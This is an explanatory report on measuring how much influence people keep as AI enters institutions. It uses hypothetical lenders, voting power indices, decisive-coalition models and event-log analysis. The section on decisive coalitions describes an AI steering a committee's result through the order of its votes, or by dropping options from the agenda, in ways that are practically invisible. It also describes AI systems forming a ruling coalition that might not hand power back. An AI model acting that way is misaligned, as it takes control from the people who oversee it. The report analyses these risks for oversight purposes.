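In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2019), the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers corporations with no human members. Mulgan wants a theory of corporate agency that will be useful to people in very different futures and help them avoid domination by corporate groups. The theory Mulgan defends, "moralised extreme collectivism", grants corporate groups full moral personhood only if they respond properly to moral reasons.

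Mulgan's test is about how a company treats people, so a company without people could in principle pass it. But a lender that treats every applicant fairly and ignores everything they tell it to do improves people's lives without adding to their influence. The test therefore cannot replace a test of whether people can change what the company does.

Legal scholars have similarly distinguished being a person from being human. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons*, Eric Orts follows the philosopher John Dewey, who suggested in 1926 that a "person" in law is simply a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". People are members of the human species, and many legal persons are not people. Orts doubts that AI systems should become legal persons, partly because corporations contain some living humans and AI systems do not. That contrast weakens as a corporation replaces its humans with AI.

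Another solution is to count non-human agents separately. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that these systems have enough power to need separate treatment, without claiming that they are conscious or deserve rights. The scheme is useful for describing who has power over whom. But if it were used to add up human influence, it would put the lending cooperative and the automated lender in the same category, since both are enterprises. The 500 households' votes would count as the power of an enterprise, and only what people did outside organisations would count as human influence.

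### Four lenders

The choice between these methods matters most in awkward cases. Suppose that four lenders each make 20,000 loans a year and, for simplicity, that every loan represents the same amount of influence.

The lending cooperative's 500 households vote on its rules. At another lender, a founder sets the rules alone and a thousand AI agents deal with the applicants. A third has eight directors, who approve everything the software proposes, including changes to the rules. The fourth has no owners, directors or staff.

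The empty lender resembles a well-known earlier example, Personless Corporation, a widget manufacturer that the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen invented in 1986. Reyes (2021) retells the story in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. The founders retire, professional managers take over, and the company eventually buys back all its shares, fires its employees and hands management to computers. In Dan-Cohen's story, the company's legal position changes little. It still enforces its contracts, gives to local charities and supports political candidates who favour its business. Anyone who measured its political influence by its donations would see no change when the last human left.

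The table gives the number of loans that would count as human influence under each method.

| Lender | Counting organisations | Counting only persons | Counting channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative whose members vote | 20,000 | 20,000, or 40 per household | 20,000, shared among whoever really decides |
| Founder with a thousand AI agents | 20,000 | 20,000, all the founder's | 20,000, if the agents follow the founder's rules |
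| Board that approves everything | 20,000 | 20,000 by formal authority, or none by real authority | Close to none, unless someone outside has control |
| Company with no people | 20,000 | None | None, unless someone outside has control |

The cooperative is the easiest case. Counting it as one organisation gives a sensible total, as long as nobody counts the households too. Dividing the loans among people is harder. With 500 voters, a single vote almost never decides anything, so testing each household separately would give the cooperative almost no human influence. Dividing the loans equally would credit 40 of them to a household that has never attended a meeting. If the members approve whatever the manager suggests, someone counting channels would still call the influence human but would credit most of it to the manager, which is probably accurate.

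Every method gives the founder's lender the same total as the cooperative, although one person has replaced 500 households. This result is perhaps strangest for counting channels, which is supposed to measure human control but scores a dictator with perfectly obedient machines as highly as a democracy. The total should be reported alongside the number of people who share the control.

It is also unclear how much the founder controls. If the agents interpreted a rule in ways the founder neither noticed nor wanted, some of the 20,000 loans would no longer count as under the founder's control. Philosophers have only begun to examine such mixtures of human and AI agency. The programme for a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

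Counting organisations fails in practice when a board approves everything, because it gives the same total of 20,000 loans whether the directors study each proposal or sign a list. Counting persons credits each director with 2,500 loans that he or she could not have changed, if formal authority is enough. If only real authority counts, the directors get no credit and all 20,000 loans disappear from the record. Counting channels keeps the 20,000 loans on record and lists a human share of roughly zero next to them.

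That zero may be wrong, however. The directors might have real control if they are able to reject the software's proposals but approve them all because they agree with them. Another board might have an identical voting record because it lacks the staff or information to do anything else. The two boards could be told apart only if the directors disagreed with a proposal. Someone at the software supplier may also be choosing the rules, in which case the influence is human but belongs to a person outside the institution.

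The empty lender is an even harder case for anyone who counts organisations, because they would have to record 20,000 loans' worth of human influence for a company with no humans in it. They could exclude companies that have no people, but then hiring one caretaker would restore all 20,000. Any cut-off based on staff or owners has this problem. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) suggests that a company's change from human to AI decision-making may be only incremental, which is another reason against a sharp cut-off.

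If human influence includes the power to change one's mind, the empty lender should get a zero for the present. A zero is harder to defend if a founder wrote the lender's rules, resigned and died, and the company still does exactly what she wanted, just as the village charity's dead donor still determines its grants. List treats designing an organisation as a role that can make a person responsible for what it does. But the founder cannot reconsider, and nobody alive can change the lender's behaviour. A historian could reasonably give her credit for the past.

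Outside control also makes it harder to justify a score of zero for the empty lender. Some of its influence would be human again if a regulator or court could order it to revise its rules, or if borrowers could go elsewhere. The same would be true if customers could persuade it to change its decisions, as the customers of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper did. A lender that approved anyone with a sad enough story would be very responsive to human judgement, but hardly anyone would call it well controlled. Influence over single loans and influence over the lending rules therefore need separate entries.

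### From four lenders to humanity

The four lenders together make 80,000 loans a year. Someone who counts organisations would attribute all 80,000 to humans. Someone who counts channels, and assumes that no outsider controls the last two lenders, would attribute 40,000. Someone who counts both the organisations and the people with real authority would count 40,000 loans twice and reach 120,000.

The method can also determine whether human influence appears to have risen or fallen. Suppose that ten years ago each lender made 15,000 loans a year and people decided on all of them. Every method that avoids double counting would have put human influence at 60,000 loans a year. Since then, it has risen by a third if organisations are the unit, but fallen by a third if only lending under human control counts. Researchers using different methods could therefore cite the same lenders as evidence for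 or against gradual disempowerment.

Counting only persons with real authority also gives 40,000, but unlike the channel method, it does not show the human share shrinking when institutions outside human control grow. Suppose the last two lenders expanded to 200,000 loans between them while the others stayed the same. A tally of persons would still give 40,000, while a tally of channels would give 40,000 out of 240,000, so the human share would have fallen from a half to a sixth. "Gradual Disempowerment" is partly about this kind of relative decline.

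No way of adding up human influence can settle whether humanity controls the result. If people ran all four lenders and each lender relaxed its rules to keep up with the others, the town might end up with a debt crisis that nobody wanted. Every loan would count as human influence, but no person or group would have controlled total lending. Sums can help show where people have lost control of an institution, but they can miss a loss of control that comes from how institutions interact.

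The channel method is the best of the three for tracking disempowerment, with data collected from organisations and any control found attributed to people. Its estimates should be no more precise than the evidence allows. A researcher who knows how many loans the four lenders make, but not how the third lender's board reaches its decisions, can say only that people control between 40,000 and 60,000 of them, and the upper figure would mean that human control has not fallen at all.

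## How can a person's influence through an institution be calculated?

The channel method attributes an institution's actions to the people whose judgement could have changed them. This is easiest to work out for bodies that vote, because their rules determine the result of each combination of votes. Researchers have used such rules to calculate voters' influence since the 1940s, mostly in parliaments and international organisations.

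A *power index* measures how often a member's vote changes the result under a given decision rule. Suppose the lender's five-member credit committee, before the automation, decides by majority whether to change its lending policy. One member's vote changes the result only if the other four split two against two. Four people can vote in 16 ways, and six are even splits. If every combination of votes is equally likely, the member's chance of changing the result is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. This probability is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. The statistician Lionel Penrose had worked out an equivalent measure in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind.

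The calculation treats every vote as a fair coin toss, although committees don't behave that way. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, explains that the assumption reflects members' right to vote either way rather than their behaviour. The index measures how much influence the voting rule alone gives them.

*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) relates this kind of power to how often people get their way. If everyone votes by coin toss, a member whose index is *b* is on the winning side with probability (1 + *b*)/2, which is 69% for a member of the credit committee. Someone with no power would still be on the winning side half the time, so getting the result one wanted is poor evidence of influence.

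### Acting, preventing and initiating

The sociologist James Coleman argued that people lose power when they pool their resources. He also wanted to know how much a body could do as a whole, and in 1971 he published three measures. A body with *n* members can vote in 2ⁿ ways. Let *w* be the number of those ways that lead to action, and let *h* be the number of those *w* ways in which the body would not have acted without a particular member's vote.

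| Measure | What it means | Formula | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body's power to act | How often a vote leads to action | *w*/2ⁿ | 16/32 = 0.5 |
| A member's power to prevent action | When the body acts, how often the member could have stopped it | *h*/*w* | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| A member's power to initiate action | When the body does not act, how often the member's support would have been enough | *h*/(2ⁿ − *w*) | 6/16 = 0.375 |

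Under majority rule, a member's powers to prevent and initiate action both equal the Banzhaf index. Under other rules they can differ widely. If the five had to be unanimous, each would have total power to prevent action but only a 1/31 power to initiate it, and the committee's power to act would fall to 1/32. If any one of five people can set off a fire alarm, each has total power to initiate action and almost none to prevent it.

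*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) found that the United Nations Security Council had been nearly immobilised from the start. The original council had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, only 57 of the 2,048 combinations of votes pass a resolution, or 2.8%. The council later grew to fifteen members and required nine votes, which reduced the share to 2.6%.

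A voting rule that gives a member a veto can also make it harder for that member to get proposals passed. In the talks that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes, so that its 33% could block them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit America's power to obtain changes as much as it increased its power to stop them, but the Americans got their veto. Leech calculated that, for decisions that need 85% of the votes, the United States has total power to prevent action and almost no power to initiate it.

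### An AI proposal that stands unless everyone objects

Many plans for human oversight of AI split something like the American veto among several people. Suppose the lender replaces its committee's majority vote with a procedure in which an AI may propose a policy change, and any proposal takes effect unless all five members object.

The calculation treats the AI as a sixth voter whose proposal counts as a yes. One person's objection changes the result only if the AI has made a proposal and the other four members have all objected. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/16, so each person's index is 1/32. The AI's choice changes the result unless all five people object, so its index is 31/32.

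| | Majority vote of five | AI proposal stands unless all five object |
|---|---|---|
| The body's power to act | 1/2 = 0.5 | 31/64 ≈ 0.484 |
| One person's Banzhaf index | 6/16 = 0.375 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| One person's power to prevent action | 0.375 | 1/31 ≈ 0.032 |
| One person's power to initiate action | 0.375 | 1/33 ≈ 0.030 |
| The AI's Banzhaf index | None | 31/32 ≈ 0.969 |
| The AI's power to prevent action | None | 1 |
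| The AI's power to initiate action | None | 31/33 ≈ 0.939 |

The body can act almost as easily as before, so the change would be hard to notice from outside. But each person's chance of changing the result has fallen to a twelfth of what it was. A member is now on the winning side 52% of the time, hardly more often than someone with no vote.

These indices can't be treated as shares, because adding them would count the same influence more than once. The five original members' indices, for example, add up to 1.875. Coleman accepted this because members of a voting body usually choose a common action rather than divide a prize. A researcher who needs shares can use *The Coleman-Shapley-Index*, which divides the body's power to act among its members. The original committee's power to act is 0.5, so each of its five members gets 0.1. Under the new procedure, the AI gets about 0.34 and each person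 0.03, so the people's combined share falls from 100% to about 31% of the body's power.

### From the committee to the world outside

Penrose studied two-level systems in which the voters in each country choose a delegate and the delegates vote in an assembly. A voter changes the assembly's decision only if her vote decides how the delegate votes and the delegate's vote decides the result. Her influence on the assembly is therefore her influence inside her country multiplied by the delegate's influence in the assembly. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) takes this product rule as an axiom and proves that only the Banzhaf index satisfies it together with two milder conditions. That is a good reason to prefer this index for measuring influence through institutions.

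Suppose the lender is one of three equal lenders that set a town's lending standard by majority. Its vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. A committee member's outward influence is then 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19. Now suppose the lender adopts the AI procedure, drives out both rivals and sets the standard alone. The lender's outside influence doubles from 0.5 to 1, but a member's falls to 1/32 × 1, or about 0.03. To restore the member's original influence, the lender's would have to reach 6, which is impossible because it is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

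The product rule is exact if the other lenders are as likely to say yes as no. A committee that decides by majority meets this condition if it has an odd number of members and each votes by coin toss, but many bodies do not. If the two other lenders each needed all five of their members to agree before saying yes, each would say yes once in 32 votes. They would disagree 6% of the time, so the member's outward influence would be about 0.02 instead of 0.19.

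The index also applies to one decision at a time. If the lender made ten times as many decisions after taking over the town, a member with a 0.03 chance of changing each one could change more in total than before. But the member would have to consider every decision, which becomes harder as the caseload grows.

Coleman used the same multiplication to calculate whether a person has more power voting alone or in a group. Gelman gives an example with nine voters. If all nine vote separately, each has an index of 0.273. If three agree to vote as their own majority decides, each of the three has 0.391 and each of the other six has 0.156. If five make such an agreement, each of the five has 0.375 and the other four have zero. The board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund also has nine members, counting its AI member, SKAI. On these figures, SKAI has the same formal power as any human director,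 and five human directors could reduce it to zero by agreeing before the meeting to vote as their majority decides.

The credit committee could protect itself in a similar way. If the five members agree that all of them will object whenever three dislike an AI proposal, each person's index rises from 0.03 to 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19. Because the lender now sets the town's standard alone, each member's outward influence is then the same as it was before the AI arrived. The members give up nothing by agreeing to this, but it only helps them block proposals. They still cannot adopt a policy the AI has not proposed.

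The same arithmetic gives a different result if the researcher counts the five people as one unit. As a bloc, they hold a joint veto over the AI's proposals, and their index is 1/2 because their choice matters whenever the AI makes a proposal. Before the change, the bloc fully controlled a lender that decided the town's standard half the time, so its outward influence was also 1/2. The bloc has therefore lost no influence, although each member counted individually has lost five-sixths of his or her influence. The bloc figure is the right one if the members can coordinate, but the individual figure is much closer to the truth if they work in different offices and answer separate emails.

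### Groups that can settle the outcome

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from groups instead of individuals. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American research institute RAND, draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their model is about *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

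Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. Under the credit committee's majority rule, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten such coalitions, each made up of three people and no AI.

Under the AI procedure, a policy takes effect if the AI proposes it and at least one person does not object. That makes five minimal coalitions, each with the AI and one person. Their size has fallen from three to two, and the human share of each from all to half. The distribution of influence has changed more sharply, since the AI belongs to all 31 groups that can now bring about a change, while each person belongs to only 16. The AI can stop a change alone by not proposing it, but the people can stop one only if all five object.

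The size and composition of a minimal coalition reflect the change but understate it. They count the AI and its human partner equally, although the AI's Banzhaf index is 31 times as high, because every approval requires the AI but any one of the five people can be the partner. The partner doesn't have to be paying attention, since not objecting is enough and a member on holiday won't object.

This is a problem for the paper's recommendation that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. The lender would always meet a requirement of one human per coalition, so a useful minimum would have to count only people who must actively agree.

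### Three ways of losing control

Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which AI erodes human control. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the original credit committee loses two of its five members, its minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two, and each remaining member's index rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Anyone who averaged the index over current members would conclude that people had gained power, so the size of the minimal coalition is the better warning sign here.

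In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. Suppose the lender adds two AI agents to its five human members and requires four votes out of seven. If the agents vote independently, every member has an index of about 0.31, and five of the 35 minimal coalitions include only humans. If the agents are copies of one model and always vote alike, they form a bloc with an index of 0.625, and each person's index drops to 0.25. Counting the AI members would not reveal this difference, because there are two in both cases.

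Park described AI agenda control in systems that propose options to managers. Such control can also work through the order in which people vote. Suppose the committee can afford only one of three projects, and its members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Hardship fund | New branch | Lower rates |
| Two members | New branch | Lower rates | Hardship fund |
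| One member | Lower rates | Hardship fund | New branch |

An AI schedules a vote between two of the projects, then a vote between the winner and the project it held back. The project it holds back always wins, provided the members vote for what they prefer each time. If the first vote is between the hardship fund and the new branch, the fund wins by three votes to two and then loses to lower rates by the same margin. If the first vote is between the branch and lower rates, the branch wins and then loses to the fund. If the first vote is between lower rates and the fund, lower rates win and then lose to the branch.

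An AI that knows the members' rankings can therefore pick the result without casting a vote. Yet in each separate vote, every person's index is 0.375 and every minimal coalition consists of three people, so by these measures humans completely control the committee.

If the AI removes a project from the list, a researcher can detect the loss by examining decisive coalitions, as long as the researcher considers every option the institution could have taken. Three members can still choose between the fund and the branch, but no group of members can choose lower rates. To notice this, somebody would have to know that lower rates had been possible. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible because people do not know about the options an AI has excluded.

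The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, so nobody outside it is needed for any decision, including one to change the rules. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to recover from this if AI systems made up the coalition. The systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive.

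However, the definition doesn't mention AI. A founder who controls every setting of an automated lender is a minimal coalition of one, so that lender has already reached the formal end state with a human in charge. The size of the coalition measures how concentrated power is, but a reader has to check who its members are to tell whether people hold that power.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. An organisation could record all of these, whereas its real coalitions may differ from the ones in its rulebook.

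### Measuring the AI agents instead

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, approach the problem from the other side and measure how independent the AI agents are. Their Collective Autonomy Index gives each agent a score on four scales that run from 0 to 1:

- how far its beliefs are independent of its human supervisor's
- how often it acts outside what the supervisor would approve
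- how far its goals differ from the supervisor's
- how often it contacts other agents without being told to

The agent's overall autonomy is a weighted average of the four. The researcher multiplies it by the agent's number of outgoing connections, divided by the best-connected agent's number, and then averages the results over all the AI agents.

In a hypothetical hospital, a diagnostic model has an autonomy of 0.605, a treatment recommender 0.505 and a resource allocator 0.560. Their connection scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The index is the average of each system's autonomy multiplied by its connection score, which is 0.376.

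This is a flawed measure of lost human control. If the hospital installed three more AI tools connected to nothing, the index would halve to 0.188, although the doctors would have no more say than before. The index also doesn't include how many people can change a decision, so it could not distinguish a majority vote from the lender's rule that all five must object.

The paper's main result is an impossibility theorem about accountability, and it does not use this index. It concerns systems with a feedback loop, in which people respond to AI agents and the agents respond to people. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the score for independent beliefs by the score for unapproved action, and they take the lowest product. They then ask whether anyone can divide responsibility for an outcome among the people and AI agents so that four conditions hold:

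- only those who affected the outcome bear any responsibility
- nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome
- at least one share is substantial
- the shares add up to 100%

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that if the lowest product in a loop of three participants is 0.7, none of the three could foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 0.3. Their shares therefore total at most 90%, and at least 10% belongs to nobody. In general, the conditions conflict once the lowest product exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest loop. For three participants, the limit is about 0.67. The hospital, at 0.175, is far below this limit, while an invented group of trading agents, at 0.621, is close to it.

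The theorem assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent works out for itself, though a version with a weaker condition also holds. It also assumes that the feedback settles into one stable result, and that participants have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it. If people review an AI's output but the AI doesn't adapt to their reactions, there is no feedback loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is. The lender's new procedure is one-way in this sense, so its responsibility could be perfectly divisible even though each member has only a 1/32 chance of changing anything.

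The foreseeability condition is also doubtful. A driver who runs a red light might have a 1% chance of hitting somebody. If he does, the condition limits his responsibility to 1%, and nobody is responsible for the other 99%, even though no AI is involved. Courts do not reason like this. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that responsibility is always divisible below the limit works only if the participants' chances of foresight add up to at least 100%, which they would not in the driver's case. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirm that the model is internally consistent, but they leave the measurement of real organisations to later work.

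### When votes are not coin tosses

Real votes lean one way, which can greatly change a power index. If the lending cooperative had 501 households and each voted by coin toss, a given household would decide the result about once in 28 votes. If each household were instead 60% likely to vote yes, the other 500 would almost never tie, and a given household would decide the result about once in 760,000 votes.

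Votes are also correlated. Suppose the original credit committee's members all follow the same AI briefing nine times out of ten and judge independently the rest of the time. A member can change the result only when they judge independently, so each member's chance of doing so falls from 0.375 to 0.0375. That is nearly as low as under the AI procedure, even though the committee still decides by majority and no AI has a vote.

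Under the AI procedure, a member's influence depends on how obvious a mistake is. Once the AI has made a proposal, a member's objection is decisive only if the other four object too. If the proposal is so bad that each member has a 90% chance of objecting, the other four will all object 66% of the time, so each member's vote is often decisive. If each member has only a 10% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that the other four all object is one in 10,000. The procedure offers some protection against absurd proposals and almost none against subtly bad ones, and the single figure of 1/32 does not show this difference.

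Treating the AI as a coin is even stranger, because somebody chose how it behaves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's conflicting preferences into a decision. It argues that collective decisions arise throughout the system's development. If the credit committee had voted by majority on the rule the AI applies, each member would have had a 0.375 chance of deciding that rule, and much of the AI's apparent power would be theirs.

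Coleman's measures describe the power that rules confer, which he treated as only one input to predicting behaviour. The measures are most useful for comparing procedures before anyone adopts them. For example, a lender's directors could calculate in a few minutes that requiring five objections instead of three would leave each reviewer with very little influence.

### Institutions that never vote

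Most decisions inside firms and agencies involve no vote. Westholm (1992), in *Votes for Sale*, points out that an institution's rules often combine collective choice with bargaining, market exchange and hierarchy. Power indices fit collective choice best. Customers who talked Anthropic's AI shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a loss had real influence even though no decision rule gave it to them.

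The standard indices also apply only to yes-or-no decisions. Many institutional decisions are about amounts, such as how large a loan to offer, or about which of several applicants to accept. *Voting Power*, a survey of the field, points to methods for analysing such choices, but these methods require more information about what people want and how they negotiate.

Some hierarchies can still be written as voting rules. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI to accept or reject claims, and its answer stands unless both the caseworker and a manager disagree. This is the same as a majority vote among the three, because any two who agree decide the claim. Each has a Banzhaf index of 0.5, so the AI has no more formal power than either human. But if the caseworker and the manager each disagree with the AI in 5% of cases, independently, they overturn only one answer in 400. As with the board that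 approves everything, an observer would have to watch how they review claims to learn whether they agree with the other 399.

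## How can an organisation's logs show what share of decisions AI makes?

Watching reviewers at work is slow and expensive, but most organisations already keep detailed records of what they do. When a lender's software registers an application or sends a letter, it usually records that step. An *event log* lists the steps in a process and shows, for each one, the case it belongs to, the activity, the time and who or what performed it. Five lines of the automated lender's log might look like this.

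| Case | Activity | Time | Performed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan 4417 | Submit application | 2 March, 09:12 | Applicant |
| Loan 4417 | Request credit record | 2 March, 09:13 | Lending software |
| Loan 4417 | Recommend refusal | 2 March, 09:13 | Scoring model |
| Loan 4417 | Approve refusal | 6 March, 14:00 | Credit committee |
| Loan 4417 | Send refusal letter | 6 March, 15:02 | Lending software |

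*Process mining* means reconstructing how an organisation works from its event logs. A program puts each case's events in order, combines thousands of cases and maps the routes they took. It can also compare those routes with the official procedure and list the cases that skipped or repeated a step, which is called conformance checking. Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues, in *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining*, date the first algorithms to the late 1990s, when organisations were struggling to describe their own processes well enough for software to run them. More than 40 companies now sell process mining software, and its users include Siemens, Uber and Deutsche Bahn. A lender could buy this software to measure how much its AI decides, but it would still have to choose what to count.

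### One meeting, 600 loans

A process mining tool can read logs from many systems only if they share a format. In 2016 the engineering association IEEE adopted one called XES (eXtensible Event Stream), which it revised in 2023. An XES file holds a log with one trace for each case, and the trace contains that case's events. Logs, traces and events can all have attributes, such as the size of a loan. Standard extensions define common attributes, such as names and times, so that they mean the same thing in every tool.

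This structure assigns each event to a single case, which fits the automated lender badly. Its committee approves 600 recommendations in one meeting, so a log organised by loan records that meeting 600 times. The log then contains 600 recommendations by the model and 600 approvals by the committee, so people appear to do half the work.

*OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) sets out a format that avoids the copying. In an OCEL 2.0 log, one event can link to any number of objects, such as loans, documents, machines or employees. Each link can have a label for the object's role in the event, such as organiser or participant in a meeting. The lender could record its meeting as one event linked to 600 loans, five approvers and the summary page they read.

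Counting events would now give 600 for the model and one for the committee, so the human share would drop from 50% to 0.2% without any change in the work. Neither figure is the share of decisions people made. A researcher should count the 600 outcomes and use the links to see who contributed to each.

OCEL 2.0 also allows an object's attributes to change over time. If the scoring model is logged as an object, the log can record that its cut-off rose from 620 to 640 on 1 March. That change may determine the outcome of more applications than the committee decides in a year.

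OCEL is not an IEEE standard. A working group spent a year and a half on an object-centric successor to XES without agreeing, partly because its members disagreed about how to balance simplicity and expressiveness, so the OCEL team released its own format. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) proposes a common core model, which may yet lead to an IEEE standard, and reports that more than ten process mining tools and libraries already build on OCEL.

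### From events to a share

The researcher must first choose which events count as decisions. A workable test is whether choosing another available option would have changed what happened to somebody. In the log for loan 4417, only the recommendation and its approval could pass this test. Both concern the same refusal, so they count as one decision.

Software projects show that counting logged events can give a misleading picture of who makes the decisions. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample log in which a developer called Alice merges a fix at 11:45 and a bot closes the related issue a minute later. The bot's step counts as an event, but Alice had already settled the matter. The paper also studies a real project's log, which covers 21,488 events over eight years. Most of those events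 came from bots and from people who reported issues but never contributed code.

Each decision then needs to be labelled as human, AI or mixed. Labelling conventions can hide much of what AI does. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, class an activity as manual whenever a person is the main actor, even if a machine helps. Under their rule, an employee registers an invoice manually even if software has already filled it in. The rule suits their purpose of classifying processes, but it would label the lender's 600 refusals as human if the committee counts as the main actor. Any published figure depends on such conventions, including figures based on the labels that online platforms enter in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

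To label a decision correctly, the researcher has to trace its inputs. If the committee read only a page that the scoring model produced, the refusal is mixed at best. Dumas and colleagues also ask whether a person, a fixed set of rules or an AI agent directs the process as a whole. A detective who sends digital evidence to an AI for analysis still directs the investigation. But if an AI agent chose which leads the detective saw and in what order, every interview could be labelled human even though the agent directed the investigation.

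The last step is to weight the decisions, because refusing a mortgage matters more than choosing the wording of a reminder. Let *wᵢ* be the stakes of decision *i*, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if AI made the decision and 0 if a person did. The weighted AI share is:

AI share = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The AI share is the total weight of the AI's decisions divided by the total weight of all decisions. Mixed decisions have no obvious value of *a*, so it is safest to calculate the share twice, counting them all first as human and then as AI, and to report the range.

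Suppose another lender decides 1,000 applications in a month.

| Who decides | Applications | Amount of each | Total amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | $1,000 | $900,000 |
| AI recommends, an officer approves | 80 | $10,000 | $800,000 |
| Officers alone | 20 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

The AI's share of decisions is 90–98% by number of applications but only 24–46% by amount. Weighting by amount is not necessarily better. A $1,000 loan may be a month's income for a fruit picker, while $100,000 may be a week's sales for a firm, so weighting each loan relative to the applicant's income could raise the AI's share again. An organisation that publishes a weighted share should also publish the weights, and preferably the share under a second set of weights.

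For the lender whose committee signs everything, every decision is mixed, so AI's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, a researcher would need to know whether the logged approvals were real judgements, which the log alone cannot show. The researcher would still need to count changes to the lending rule separately.

### Labelling a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies labels like these to a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that the company's customers had built on Claude. Claude labelled each call from the surrounding text. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

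People appeared to be involved in 73% of calls on average, but the share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks tend to have higher stakes, weighting calls by their stakes would lower the average.

Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes labelled calls as having involvement when they had none. For example, a message from a person may be content the agent is moderating rather than an instruction to it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. This bound covers only involvement visible in the record, because Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work afterwards.

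The number of calls can also be a poor measure of the number of decisions. An agent that edits a file fifty times makes fifty calls, while an agent that grants a refund may make only one. Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' calls into whole sessions, so it could not group them into decisions.

An organisation could supplement the weighted share with other measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what their AI systems have permission to do, and how researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough. For example, a rise in high-stakes use would be more worrying if defects in the AI's work also rose. Permission lists are particularly useful alongside a log because they cover actions that an agent could take but never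 has.

None of these measures has a set level at which somebody should intervene. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has reported figures on AI's role in its development work and on its ability to oversee its agents, but has proposed no thresholds that would trigger limits. Without a threshold, an organisation's AI share of 46% is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing it with the organisation's share a year earlier, calculated in the same way, would make it more informative.

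### An insurer's 1,034 flags

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) used an OCEL 2.0 log to compare people and AI at If P&C, an insurer with about 4 million customers in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Three of the four researchers worked for the company. Some of its claims contain parts that need special treatment, but the nature of these parts is confidential. Claim handlers traditionally looked for and reported them, and specialist investigators then chose which to pursue.

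In September 2024, the insurer introduced a system based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in one of its 77 lines of business. The model read the description and notes for each claim and predicted whether it contained such a part. Handlers kept working as before, so the log recorded both methods for five months.

Customers made 3,743 claims in that time. Handlers flagged claim parts in 68 of them, or 1.8%, and the model flagged 1,034, or 27.6%. Investigators opened 26 investigations. The handlers and the model had both flagged 18 of these, the model alone 5, and the handlers alone 3.

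The AI's share of the decisions depends almost entirely on which step counts as the decision.

| What the researcher counts | AI's part | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 1,034 of 1,102 | 94% |
| Investigated claims that the AI had flagged | 23 of 26 | 88% |
| Investigated claims that only the AI had flagged | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| Investigations opened | 0 of 26 | 0% |

The 19% comes closest to measuring influence, because it estimates how many investigations would not have happened without the model. By the same reasoning, 3 of the 26 investigations depended on the handlers alone, and all 26 depended on the investigators. With so few cases, two or three more could change these shares noticeably. The Decoder reports that AI writes 75% of new code at Google. That figure is similarly ambiguous, because people review the code and may give every final approval.

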